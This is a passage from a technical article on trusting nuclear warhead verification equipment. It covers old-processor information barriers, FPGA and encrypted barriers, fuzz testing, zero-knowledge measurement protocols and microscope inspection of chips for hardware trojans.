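Chips of this family have never gone out of production, and the total made may have reached ten billion. Western Design Center, an Arizona company, still sells them. Its current version uses a different type of transistor circuit and has extra instructions, so the hobbyists' diagram of the original does not describe it. Anyone making a chip today could also know about IBX II, so the main reason to trust an old chip does not apply to a new one.

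Freely available designs that reproduce the 6502 on an FPGA help inspectors understand the chip, but a forger could also use them to make a modern copy with an extra circuit. By Kütt and Glaser's figures, the 6502's features are nearly 600 times larger than those of a 14-nanometre chip, so a modern chip of the same size would have room for the original circuit and a vast amount of extra logic.

The label on a chip is poor evidence of what is inside. *Inside a counterfeit 8086 processor* (Ken Shirriff, 2020) describes buying what looked like an Intel processor from 1978. Under a microscope, it turned out to be an unrelated chip with fewer than 1,000 transistors, while the real one has 29,000. Switching this fake on would have exposed it, because it could not have worked as a processor, but a government would make a fake that worked.

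Even some of the Princeton group's own 6502 chips may have been relabelled. In their 2017 talk, Kütt and Glaser showed five chips and listed two of them as made by Rockwell in 2000 and 2012, but Rockwell had spun off its chip business under another name in 1999.

The argument does not cover some other parts of the device. Every number in the spectrum comes from the converter, a closed commercial chip. It receives the height of every pulse, so a hidden circuit inside it would have enough information to recognise a particular kind of object. The high-voltage supply is a modern sealed module, chosen mainly for safety. The Apple IIe has two custom chips that control its memory and its inputs and outputs, because Apple wanted to use fewer parts than in earlier models. An older Apple II, with more chips but simpler ones, might be easier to inspect.

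The detector is also a modern commercial product. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose testing several components of a measuring system at once by challenging the complete system and checking its responses for signs of tampering. They tried this on a sodium iodide spectrometer. Such a test could cover the detector and converter, which the processor's age does not protect.

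The host would have its own objections to the prototype. It can save spectra on a floppy disk and has a demonstration mode that displays the spectrum on the screen. These features are useful in a laboratory, but a host would want the disk drive and screen removed before the prototype was used on a warhead. A single processor also handles the secret data and controls the result, without the separation between red and black sides that TRIS has.

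### Proving that the chip is old

Kütt and Glaser recognised in 2017 that they would have to prove each 6502 chip genuine. They listed four possible methods: X-ray images of the chip, forensic dating, proof of where it came from, and tests of its logic. They noted that only one of these needs to work.

Logic tests would catch an unrelated chip like Shirriff's, but not a good copy with a dormant switch. Dating the plastic package would not be enough either, because a forger could put new silicon in an old package. Checking the chip's provenance looks more promising. One of the group's chips came from a 1982 arcade machine, and many such machines still exist. If both sides picked one together at short notice, from a seller that neither had chosen in advance, anyone who wanted to alter it would have little opportunity. Both sides would then have to guard the chip until the measurement.

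Kütt and Glaser also suggest building a computer just for this purpose, with a 6502 or another old processor and a few memory chips. This seems the most useful next step. It would eliminate Apple's custom chips, the keyboard, the video circuits and the disk drive. They say ordinary parts could replace the high-voltage module too. The converter would remain unless the designers built one from simpler components.

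### Templates on punched cards

If a memory chip stores the template, both sides have to examine that chip and the electronics that read it. Glaser and colleagues propose instead storing the template on a punched card that works with a simple electromechanical reader. The template would then exist electronically only in working memory, while the device is on.

Their card holds 512 bits. The 12 template numbers take 24 bits each, or 288 in total. The host chooses another 208 bits arbitrarily, and the last 16 are a checksum that detects reading errors.

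The host prepares the card in private by measuring one of its own warheads. At the first joint session, the device reads the card and displays a hash of its contents, which the inspector writes down. The device then measures a reference warhead that both sides trust. If this measurement matches the one on the card, both sides accept the card. At each later inspection, the inspector checks that the device shows the same hash before it measures anything.

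The hash makes it practically impossible for the host to substitute another card unnoticed. The arbitrary bits keep the hash from revealing the template, provided the host chooses them at random. Without these bits, an inspector could use a computer model to produce likely templates, hash each one and look for a match. The bits leave up to $2^{208}$, or about $4\times10^{62}$, combinations to try, even for someone who has guessed all 12 numbers correctly.

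The inspector still has to trust the device that calculates the hash, since a rigged one could display the old hash for a new card. The 4,000-byte program also has no hash function, so adding one would give both sides more code to read.

A card also lets the host reveal part of the template without any software. The two sides place an opaque mask over it, with openings that show only certain bits. Each count is a 24-bit binary number, so if the first 11 bits are zero, the count is below $2^{13}$, or 8,192. One proposed mask would let the inspector confirm that the counts in bins 5 to 8 are below 8,192 and those in bins 9 to 12 are below 4,096. Another would show all of bin 11, where most of the counts come from the thorium rods. Both sides know how much the rods should contribute, so the inspector could check whether the host had hidden a radiation source nearby to upset the calibration.

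Whether a host would agree to reveal even this much is a political question. Glaser and colleagues note that American emergency responders are allowed to send the gamma spectrum of a nuclear device over the internet for analysis if nothing links it to a particular weapon design.

Kütt and Glaser have also considered putting the program itself on punched cards. At 64 bytes per card, 4,000 bytes would need 63 cards. Both sides could check the holes by eye, but they would still need to confirm that the card reader transmitted the data correctly.

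### Simpler than a 6502

In 2019, Glaser invited other researchers to build something simpler than IBX II or to find a way to defeat it. Kowitt and colleagues have since built a simpler device, the neutron-counting circuit with no processor. They say old computers "ease but do not eliminate" the difficulty of inspecting digital equipment, because both sides still have to authenticate the stored program.

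That criticism is fair, but they also say that every digital platform has components smaller than a micrometre, which nobody can test individually. This is not true of the 6502, whose manufacturer used an 8-micrometre process. Its transistors are visible under an optical microscope.

Their circuit is also less flexible than IBX II. Engineers have to adjust or replace physical components to measure a different part of the neutron signal. With IBX II, the two governments could agree on new energy bins or a new threshold and change a few bytes of the program. They would then need to check only those bytes and confirm that the rest of the program had not changed.

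## Ways to trust a device without inspecting all of it

The Apple II barrier works because comparing two spectra takes little computing power. Other measurements need more. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz expects future treaties to rely increasingly on software and programmable chips, which nobody can check just by looking at them. To trust equipment they cannot inspect completely, engineers have tried splitting the supply of parts between the two sides, encrypting or testing a complicated computer's output, and designing measurements that never record the secret.

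### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Sandia's Modular ReProgrammable Information Barrier keeps the red and black sides of TRIS, but the host and the inspector supply different parts of the device. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes this design, in which the host supplies the red-side hardware that processes the secret data and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each party brings its own black side to receive the result.

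Brotz counts equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it from a shop. By this definition, the host supplies the hardware and the inspector supplies the firmware. This eases the dispute over last access, because each side has the last private access to the part that protects it best. The host's hardware can stop secrets from leaving, and the inspector's firmware determines whether the object passes.

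An inspector could still write firmware that leaks the spectrum by disguising pieces of it as results. The host can read the code beforehand and compare the loaded file with the version it read. Its hardware can also limit leaks by letting only a few agreed values cross to the black sides, and only at a fixed time. The host's black side could show what the red side sent. But the host would have to examine or shield the inspector's black side, in case it contained a radio receiver that picked up stray signals.

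A host could build hardware that ignores the firmware, feeds it false detector pulses or changes the answer on the way out. It cannot simply rig the display, because the inspector reads the answer on its own black side. Blind tests and random selection of circuit boards would give some protection against the other tricks. The firmware could also sign its result with a secret key, so that the inspector would notice a later change. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020), in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, expected that a processor would probably need to sign or encrypt data. But a signature would not reveal false detector pulses, and a host that controls the chip might copy the key. The host would also worry that a signature, which looks like random bits, could hide part of a spectrum.

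Polack and colleagues, working on an earlier modular design, also wanted to limit what any processor could see or control. Data would flow in one direction, from the detector to a module that sorts the pulses into a spectrum, and then to the processor and the display, so a processor that recognised a warhead could not change how the modules before it behaved. The two parties could also supply alternating modules, so that each controlled the inputs and outputs of the other's.

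In this design, people would set the energy bins with small switches on the sorting module. TRIS records 1,024 channels and then reduces them to 16 groups, whereas the new module would produce only a limited number of bins from the start. This protects the host well, because the processor never receives the detailed spectrum. It helps the inspector less, because if 16 numbers are enough to match a warhead component, they are also enough for a hidden switch to recognise one.

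### Why Sandia chose an FPGA

Brotz, Polack and colleagues chose an FPGA over a microprocessor for the device described in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (2023). A microprocessor can carry out every instruction its maker built in, including those the program never uses, and somebody might exploit these unneeded functions. With an FPGA, designers can configure only the circuits that the measurement requires.

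That simplifies the agreed design but not the chip that implements it. Kowitt and colleagues object that modern chips have features too small to inspect, and this applies to FPGAs too. Most leading FPGA makers are American, which would do little to reassure a Russian or Chinese inspector at an American site.

An FPGA's configuration is harder to read than a short program. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware language. Software turns this description into a netlist, which lists the logic elements and their connections, and other software turns the netlist into the file that configures the chip. Brotz proposes starting from an agreed list of functions, forbidding all others, and checking each stage against the one before it.

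Once both sides trust a configuration file, they can compare later copies with it bit by bit, which leaves very little doubt. It is much harder to show that the file implements everything in the netlist and nothing else. Brotz says that in many cases the tools for comparing a file with its netlist are still a research topic or do not exist. One organisation could test another's tools by secretly altering some designs and counting how many alterations the tools find.

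### One barrier for many measurements

Sandia also wants to avoid building a new barrier for every measurement. Nobody knows what a future treaty will let inspectors measure, and Polack and colleagues point out that negotiations leave no time for a full engineering cycle. They studied TRIS, TRADS, a neutron counter called MC-15 and a neutron imager called CONFIDANTE. All four analyse a histogram, a set of counts sorted into bins, so the same few types of module could serve them all.

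TRIS and TRADS used the same trusted processor and shared procedures for authenticating it, which sets some precedent for reusing a trusted design across devices. With a reprogrammable barrier, the parties could agree on one hardware design and one way of examining it, then concentrate on the new firmware for each measurement. Brotz and colleagues also expect to reuse parts of the firmware, such as the code that processes detector pulses.

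This makes sense if a treaty requires several kinds of measurement. For a single measurement, it conflicts with Karpius and Williams's advice to leave out every unneeded function, because general-purpose hardware will always have some. A flaw in a shared barrier would also undermine every measurement that relies on it. The project was still under way in 2024, when Polack, Brotz and colleagues presented *Progress Towards the Development of a Modular Reprogrammable Information Barrier*.

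### Encrypted measurements on ordinary computers

Another Sandia team replaced the custom hardware with cryptography. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that collects data from a mock warhead and records them as encrypted outputs, which inspectors can analyse later, anywhere.

People can calculate with some kinds of encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, suppose the host adds the same secret number to two counts. The inspector can subtract one total from the other to find the true difference without learning either count. Practical methods are far more complex.

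The inspector would no longer depend on the host's computer for the analysis. But encryption protects data only after the software receives them and does not show whether the spectrum is true, so the inspector must still trust the detector and the computer that collects and encrypts the data. Negus and colleagues expect inspectors to check these steps with tools they already have.

If inspectors keep the encrypted data, anyone who breaks the encryption or obtains the key could recover the host's secret decades later. An ordinary barrier avoids this risk by erasing the spectrum. Negus and colleagues call their calculations provably secure, but such proofs usually depend on assumptions, for example that certain mathematical problems are hard or that the parties keep their keys secret. Some warhead designs stay in service for decades, so those assumptions would have to hold for a long time.

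In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues used machine learning to build a barrier that could run on commercial systems. It identified weapons-grade nuclear material in data from common gamma-ray detectors with over 90% accuracy. At exactly 90%, about 100 of every 1,000 objects would get the wrong result, which is too many for a treaty. The accuracy figure also does not show how many of the errors were false passes.

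A trained model is also hard to authenticate. People can read a short program like the one in IBX II, but nobody can read the numbers inside a large trained model and reliably predict how it will treat an unfamiliar object. An inspector would have to trust the training data as well as the computer.

### Comparing a device with its earlier behaviour

In differential fuzz testing, an inspector checks for changes in what a device does without opening it. The inspector runs the device through a random series of settings, including abnormal ones, and records the output. After the host has had the device, the inspector repeats the series and compares the results. The host must not know the series in advance.

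The New START procedures show why an inspector might want such a test. Vavrek and colleagues describe how inspectors who supplied equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and stored it between uses in a building it controlled.

Even an unaltered device gives slightly different spectra each time, so Vavrek and colleagues score each pair of spectra with

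$$\frac{\chi^2}{\nu}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(p_j-p'_j)^2}{p_j+p'_j},$$

where $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the counts in channel $j$ in the first and second series, and $J$ is the number of channels, 1,024 in their experiment. Random variation alone gives a score of about 1. A channel that rose from 1,000 counts to 1,100 would contribute nearly 5 to the sum.

The researchers tested the method on a sodium iodide detector similar to the one in TRIS, using a weak caesium source and 100 different settings. They first planted an alteration that added 10% to the counts during one particular hour. This pushed 38 of the 100 scores above the alarm threshold of 2, while no score from the unaltered device exceeded that threshold.

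Another alteration, which responded to the number of counts, set off 70 alarms out of 100. For this test Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because changes in the surroundings had affected the detector. Even then, the unaltered device seemed to give a false alarm on its first measurement.

The time-dependent alteration was easy to find because the inspector varied the device's clock, and about a third of the tested times fell in the critical hour. If each test has a probability $q$ of activating an alteration, the chance that $N$ independent tests all miss it is

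$$P_{\text{miss}}=(1-q)^N.$$

If $q$ is one third, ten tests would all miss the alteration less than 2% of the time, but if $q$ is one in 10,000, even 100 tests would all miss it 99% of the time. If the alteration responds only to plutonium and the inspector tests with caesium, $q$ is zero and no number of tests will reveal it. Vavrek and colleagues recognise this and say inspectors may need uranium and plutonium sources.

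In the proposed procedure, the host returns the device after the warhead measurement so that the inspector can repeat the tests. This conflicts with Tolk's rule that inspectors lose access once a system has measured a sensitive item. The inspector could instead repeat the tests before the measurement, but the host must then have no private access to the device between the repeated tests and the measurement.

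Information barriers also limit fuzz testing. They typically release only one to six bits, which leaves little to compare, and systems like TRIS deliberately give users few settings to change. Fuzz testing would probably work better on a design like the AMS/IB, which let inspectors see raw data from unclassified samples. Even then, the inspector must trust that the device was uncompromised during the first series of tests. Li, Vavrek and Peisert's 2026 work extends the method to comparisons between detectors, which could let an inspector use a second instrument as the reference.

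### Filling the detectors in advance

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. In each pair, she puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket.

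Suppose each of these buckets held 640 marbles and each bag held 37. Bob finds 677 marbles in both buckets, so he knows the bags held the same number, but he cannot work out that number because he never saw the 640. Alice could prepare one uneven pair of buckets to hide a difference between the bags, but Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a way to verify a warhead without revealing its design. A neutron beam passes through the object onto a set of detectors, which would normally record an image of its interior. Before the inspection, the host privately preloads each detector with enough counts to cancel out the image of a genuine warhead. If the object matches, every detector ends at the same agreed total.

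In this invented example, the agreed total is 100 and there are only three detectors.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Counts from a genuine warhead | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Total for the genuine warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Counts from a fake | 30 | 80 | 45 |
| Total for the fake | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A detector with no object in front of it would also record 100, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead from a uniform result. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detector 2, perhaps because someone has removed material from the middle.

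Random variation could still reveal the secret. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a warhead contributes 300 counts at one detector. If the host preloaded exactly 700 every time, only the warhead's 300 would vary, typically by about $\sqrt{300}\approx17$. An inspector who saw many results could infer the 300 from this spread. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies at random. The total then varies by about $\sqrt{700+300}\approx32$, regardless of how the 1,000 counts divide between preload and warhead.

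### Stopping a preload made for a fake

A dishonest host could prepare a preload that cancels out the image of a fake. To prevent this, the host must also present a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, with its own preload, and the inspector decides at the last moment which preload goes with which object. If one preload fits the fake and the other fits the genuine warhead, there is a 50% chance that the inspector pairs them the way the host needs. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. The five-round figure is closer to 97%, because the host has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting the pairing it needs every time.

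Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the calculation to $n$ objects, including the reference. If a mismatched object passes by chance with probability $\beta$, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is at most

$$P=\frac{1}{n}+\beta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With ten objects and $\beta=0.1$, this is 19%. Further rounds would reduce it.

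They also tested the method with bubble detectors, which contain tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the detector needs no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could tap. They used seven detectors, with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They confirmed a matching pattern and could distinguish patterns that differed significantly. This was good evidence for the principle, but the test covered only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and the objects were much simpler than a warhead.

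The inspector could take some of the detectors home. To check that others worked, the inspector could ask the host to clear them and expose them again. Each side would measure the neutron beam with its own equipment. These checks replace much of the work of examining a computer, but they do not show that the reference warhead is genuine.

### When the totals do not match

A Sandia panel reviewed the method soon after its publication. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that if the inspector has no trusted reference, the objects could all match each other and all be empty containers. TRIS needs a trusted warhead when the parties record the template. The preload method needs one at every inspection, so someone has to guard it for years.

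The method also protects the secret only when the result is uniform. In the example above, if the neutron beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show 70, 40 and 55, and the inspector could subtract these from 100 to get the whole image. A slightly misplaced object would reveal its edges. Even an error too small to notice in one measurement could leak information over many inspections. The risk of exposing the secret discourages a host from cheating, but an honest host also faces it whenever something goes wrong.

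Repeating a test is quick in computer cryptography, but each warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. The panel thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable even without the preload, because it gives the inspector a role in a measurement that the host otherwise controls. Inspectors could also make this choice with other kinds of detector.

The preload creates another problem. Once the host has prepared the instrument, it contains secret information and the inspector can no longer authenticate it. *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau and Krentz-Wee, 2017) tries to solve this with a method that removes the secret from the computer's memory but puts it in the detectors.

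### Cancelling one object against another

CONFIDANTE, Sandia's alternative, needs no preload. A neutron detector sits inside a rotating cylindrical mask, with one object on each side. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the opposite half blocks neutrons. If the objects are identical, the neutrons the mask blocks from one exactly offset those it lets through from the other.

Divide each object into small parts. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the count rates that matching parts of the two objects would produce without the mask, and let $m_i(\theta)$ be the fraction of neutrons that the mask lets through from the first part at angle $\theta$. In an ideal system, the detector's total rate is

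$$R(\theta)=\sum_i\left[a_i\,m_i(\theta)+b_i\,(1-m_i(\theta))\right].$$

If $a_i=b_i$ for every part, the terms containing $m_i$ cancel, so the rate stays the same as the mask turns. The inspector could therefore watch the data throughout a successful measurement without learning the object's shape.

Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster tested CONFIDANTE at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with two plutonium dioxide hemispheres (*Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, 2018). With the hemispheres in matching positions, 25 hours of data were consistent with a constant rate (p = 0.17). After the team turned one hemisphere 90 degrees, 15 hours of data were enough to show a mismatch (p < 0.01). A 48-hour measurement of the mismatched pair produced an image of the difference between them.

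These tests used real plutonium compounds, which makes them more relevant than tests with metal cubes. But turning a hemisphere by 90 degrees is a large change, and a dishonest host would try a much smaller one. The measurements were also slow, with less than one neutron detected per second.

A misaligned warhead could reveal its outline, as with the preload. The host can reduce this risk by not recording the mask's angle, which isn't needed to test whether the rate is constant. The equipment could also display just one number, measuring how much the rate varies. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*, nobody could work out the design from that number, even after an accidental misalignment.

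However, an inspector who can see the count rate learns about the objects even when they match perfectly, because the average rate depends on how many neutrons they emit. An inspector who also knew the distances and the detector's efficiency could estimate the objects' neutron output. The preload method avoids this by fixing the total count in advance.

The early prototype sent its data to a laptop, but the electronics have since become much simpler. *CONFIDANTE Demonstration Prototype Report* (Marleau and Krentz-Wee) found that a spherical mask should distinguish best between the objects studied. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines such a mask with an analogue circuit that separates neutrons from gamma rays. An alarm sounds if the count at any mask position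 falls outside its upper and lower limits. Over 20 trials, the alarm rates for matching and non-matching objects agreed with the team's predictions.

The two sides could examine this circuit far more easily than a laptop. The inspector would still need a trusted warhead for comparison. The inspector would also have to make sure that the mask was turning, because a stationary mask would produce a constant rate for any two objects, and Sweany and colleagues assume that the host controls the mask's movement.

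### Hiding an object behind a foil

The uranium foil in Kowitt and colleagues' 2026 neutron system works much like Alice's extra marbles. Suppose the foil contains 3 units of uranium-235 and the object contains 5. The neutrons pass through both, so the measurement depends on the total of 8. If the inspector measures a trusted reference and another object behind the same foil, equal results suggest that the two objects match but don't reveal the 5. The inspector might still learn that the object contains no more than 8 units. A thicker foil would hide more but let fewer neutrons through.

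For instruments that the inspector supplies, Kowitt and colleagues suggest making $n$ copies. The host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. They put the probability of an undetected malicious substitution at

$$p=\frac{2}{n(n-1)},$$

which is about 2.2% for ten copies. But this is the chance that two altered copies both survive. If the inspector altered only one copy, perhaps to record extra data, it would survive with probability $2/n$, or 20%. Reducing that to 1% would take 200 copies.

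Kowitt and colleagues also report that in 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a zero-knowledge method that uses deep learning, so interest in such methods extends beyond the United States and its allies. However, a neural network would probably be as hard to authenticate as Padilla and colleagues' barrier.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that physical zero-knowledge systems often depend on specialised hardware and limited one-time measurements. It proposes using cryptography to exchange data about warheads and track them over time, alongside other verification methods. Such records could help an inspector follow a trusted reference warhead between inspections, but could not show that the warhead was genuine.

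## Checking a finished chip against its published design

Publishing a chip's design lets both sides read it, but does not show that the factory followed it or that nobody has swapped the chip since. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors, lists three ways to link a chip to its design. Designers can lock the circuit so that it works only after they load a key, which protects them against a dishonest factory. Each chip can be tracked through manufacture in a public record. Or someone can photograph the circuit under a microscope and compare the images with the design.

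The lock would not reassure an inspector who distrusts the designer, and the record is only as reliable as the people who write it. The microscope is more useful here because each side can use its own.

In a microscope comparison, the inspector picks sample chips, exposes their layers and photographs them, then works out the circuit, compares it with the design, and decides what the result implies for the unopened chips. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits and describes how examiners expose and photograph the layers. They usually dissolve the plastic package with acid. They often cut one chip in half to measure its layers, then etch or polish the layers off another, photographing each before removing it. A microscope captures only a small area at high magnification, so software joins thousands of overlapping images and lines up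 the layers.

Software or a person then identifies the transistors, the wires and the vias (the vertical connections between layers), and traces how they connect to produce a netlist. The inspector can skip the netlist and compare shapes directly if the designer has published the layout, meaning the exact shapes on every layer. With only the published logic, the inspector has to recover the whole netlist correctly before comparing anything.

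### Rebuilding the 6502

Hobbyists in the Visual 6502 project have done most of what this check requires for the 6502, the processor in the Apple II barrier. They traced its circuit diagram from photographs of a bare chip. The chip measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, so an image with half-micrometre pixels needs about 67 million of them, and each 8-micrometre feature is 16 pixels across. An optical microscope is enough to see these features, and a patient person can check the tracing by eye.

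The MOnSter 6502, the working copy built from separate transistors, runs ordinary 6502 programs, though more slowly than the chip. This is good evidence the diagram is right, because most wrong connections would make programs fail.

However, nobody compared the chip with a published design. Kütt and Glaser note that the original design information is unavailable, so the hobbyists' diagram has to be the reference. Both sides would also have to agree on a version of the chip. The earliest 6502s lacked a working instruction for rotating bits to the right, so a genuine chip may not match the diagram.

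### Smaller features need far more pixels

An electron microscope scans a chip one pixel at a time. If it spends a time $\tau$ on each pixel, and the pixels have width $p$, then scanning an area $A$ of one layer takes

$$t=\frac{A\,\tau}{p^2}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 2 microseconds. Scanning a square millimetre then takes 53 minutes with 25-nanometre pixels, which suit a chip from around 2000, and 23 days with the 1-nanometre pixels that the newest chips need. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope would need about 52 years to scan a single layer. More microscopes, or instruments with many electron beams, would shorten this, but the chip has more than a dozen layers to scan.

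Most of the public research is on older chips. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers that state a feature size cover manufacturing processes between 180 and 28 nanometres, which factories introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover processes at 22 nanometres or below. Companies and governments may be able to do more than they publish, but a secret method would not help two rivals who both have to accept the result.

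### A blind test on four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well an examiner could find small differences between chips and their design files. The chips were made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Moos had designed them earlier and still had the files. The team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The examiners then compared the chips with the altered files without knowing what had changed or where.

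Modern digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple logical operation. Moos made ten changes at random positions in each design. To the examiners, four looked like extra logic cells on the chip and six like replaced cells. The examiners ground and etched away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer was visible, photographed it with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with others with the same label.

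| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

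The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, using a few days of microscope and computer time per chip, which is impressive for a university laboratory. The false alarms are also manageable. On the 28-nanometre chip, the software flagged 367 cells, seven of which had really changed, and a person could check them all in a day or two. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms overall, so a cleaner room would reduce the number.

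Ten changes per chip are too few to establish a detection rate. A method that missed a quarter of all changes would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The examiners also looked only at the lowest layer, where the cells are. Two chips with identical cells can do different things if their wiring differs, so a full check would have to cover the wiring layers above as well. The team assumed that the original design was honest, which a second government would want to check for itself.

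*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the same images with better software, which averaged many copies of each type of cell to remove noise. The new analysis missed none of the 40 changes. It gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but more on the 65-nanometre one, where the software mistook bright spots for vias. The results show that the three earlier misses came from the analysis, not the images, although this was not a blind test because the earlier results were already public. The paper also reports that some cells with different functions look alike in such images, and recommends that designers of high-security chips avoid those cells.

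### Inspecting a chip without destroying it

An electron microscope can examine only chips that nobody will use again. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, developed IRIS ("Infra-Red, In Situ"), a cheap way to look inside a chip while it stays on its circuit board (Huang, 2023). Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light at about 1,050 nanometres, so the light can enter through the back of the chip, reflect off the lowest metal wiring and return to a camera. According to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Lets You Peer at Chips' Inner Workings*, a suitable camera costs about $180 and takes a few minutes to modify.

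With a 10x lens, each image covers a patch of silicon 0.8 millimetres wide. bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) describes the software that joins these images into a picture of the whole chip. The method suits "a select but common type of chip", according to 38C3's *IRIS*, the announcement of Huang's talk at a German hacker congress. Light has to reach the back of the silicon. Many small modern packages leave that side bare, but the thick package of a 1980s 6502 would block the light.

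The wavelength limits how much detail the camera can show. The smallest distance that a microscope can resolve is roughly

$$d=\frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A typical ten-times lens has an NA of about 0.28, which gives a resolution of about 1.9 micrometres. On Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre chip, a square 2 micrometres wide would hold about six cells, including blank ones that only fill space. An infrared image of that chip could show its large blocks, such as memory, but not a single changed cell.

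Huang therefore combines the images with electrical self-tests, which check the small parts of the circuit. A tampered chip could pass those tests if it had extra circuitry to produce the expected answers. But that circuitry would take up space, and the infrared image is meant to rule it out. The argument is good for chips whose self-tests cover nearly all of the logic, but weaker for small additions that the tests never exercise.

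X-rays can show fine detail with less damage, but this requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland have used one to image parts of commercial processors, with a resolution of about 15 nanometres in 2017 and 4 nanometres in 2024. Kowitt and colleagues state that X-rays cannot resolve 50-nanometre parts, which is true of ordinary X-ray machines but not of synchrotrons like this one. However, the Swiss team examined tiny pieces cut from the chips, and few countries have a suitable synchrotron.

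| Method | Finest detail | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | About 0.3 µm | Hours for a chip like the 6502 | No |
| Infrared through the back | About 2 µm with a ten-times lens | A series of photographs | Yes |
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres | 12 to 50 hours per mm² of one layer in the blind test | No |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 4 to 15 nm | Hours or days for a tiny region | Not when examiners cut out a sample |

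The two sides could buy a batch of chips, take infrared images of all of them, and draw a few at random to dissect for electron imaging. A factory prints all the chips in a batch from the same patterns, so an alteration in those patterns would appear in every dissected chip. The infrared images would show whether the remaining chips look like the dissected ones, and a second set taken just before the measurement would reveal most substitutions. An alteration smaller than 2 micrometres in only a few chips could still go undetected, and the inspector would rely on the random draw to catch it.

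### How much of an open chip is open

OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is the best-known open design for a security chip. Its main job is to check that a computer starts with genuine software. Anyone can read the source code for its digital circuits, along with the documentation and tests. But other parts that a factory needs to make the chip are not public: the factory's standard cells, some memory and analogue circuits, and the final layout of the commercial version.

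An outsider who photographed such a chip would therefore have no published layout to compare it with. They would have to recover the entire netlist and then show that it implements the published source code, which is much harder than matching shapes. For this kind of inspection, a published layout matters more than whether the chip is "open source".

Designers can publish the layout if they use an older process. SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer, has released the design rules and standard cells for its 130-nanometre process. Chips made with this process have larger features than any of the four chips in the blind test, so a university could image them. They could easily run a program like the Apple II barrier's. But *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* describes open hardware as far behind the best closed designs, and nobody could build a competitive AI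 accelerator with a 130-nanometre process.

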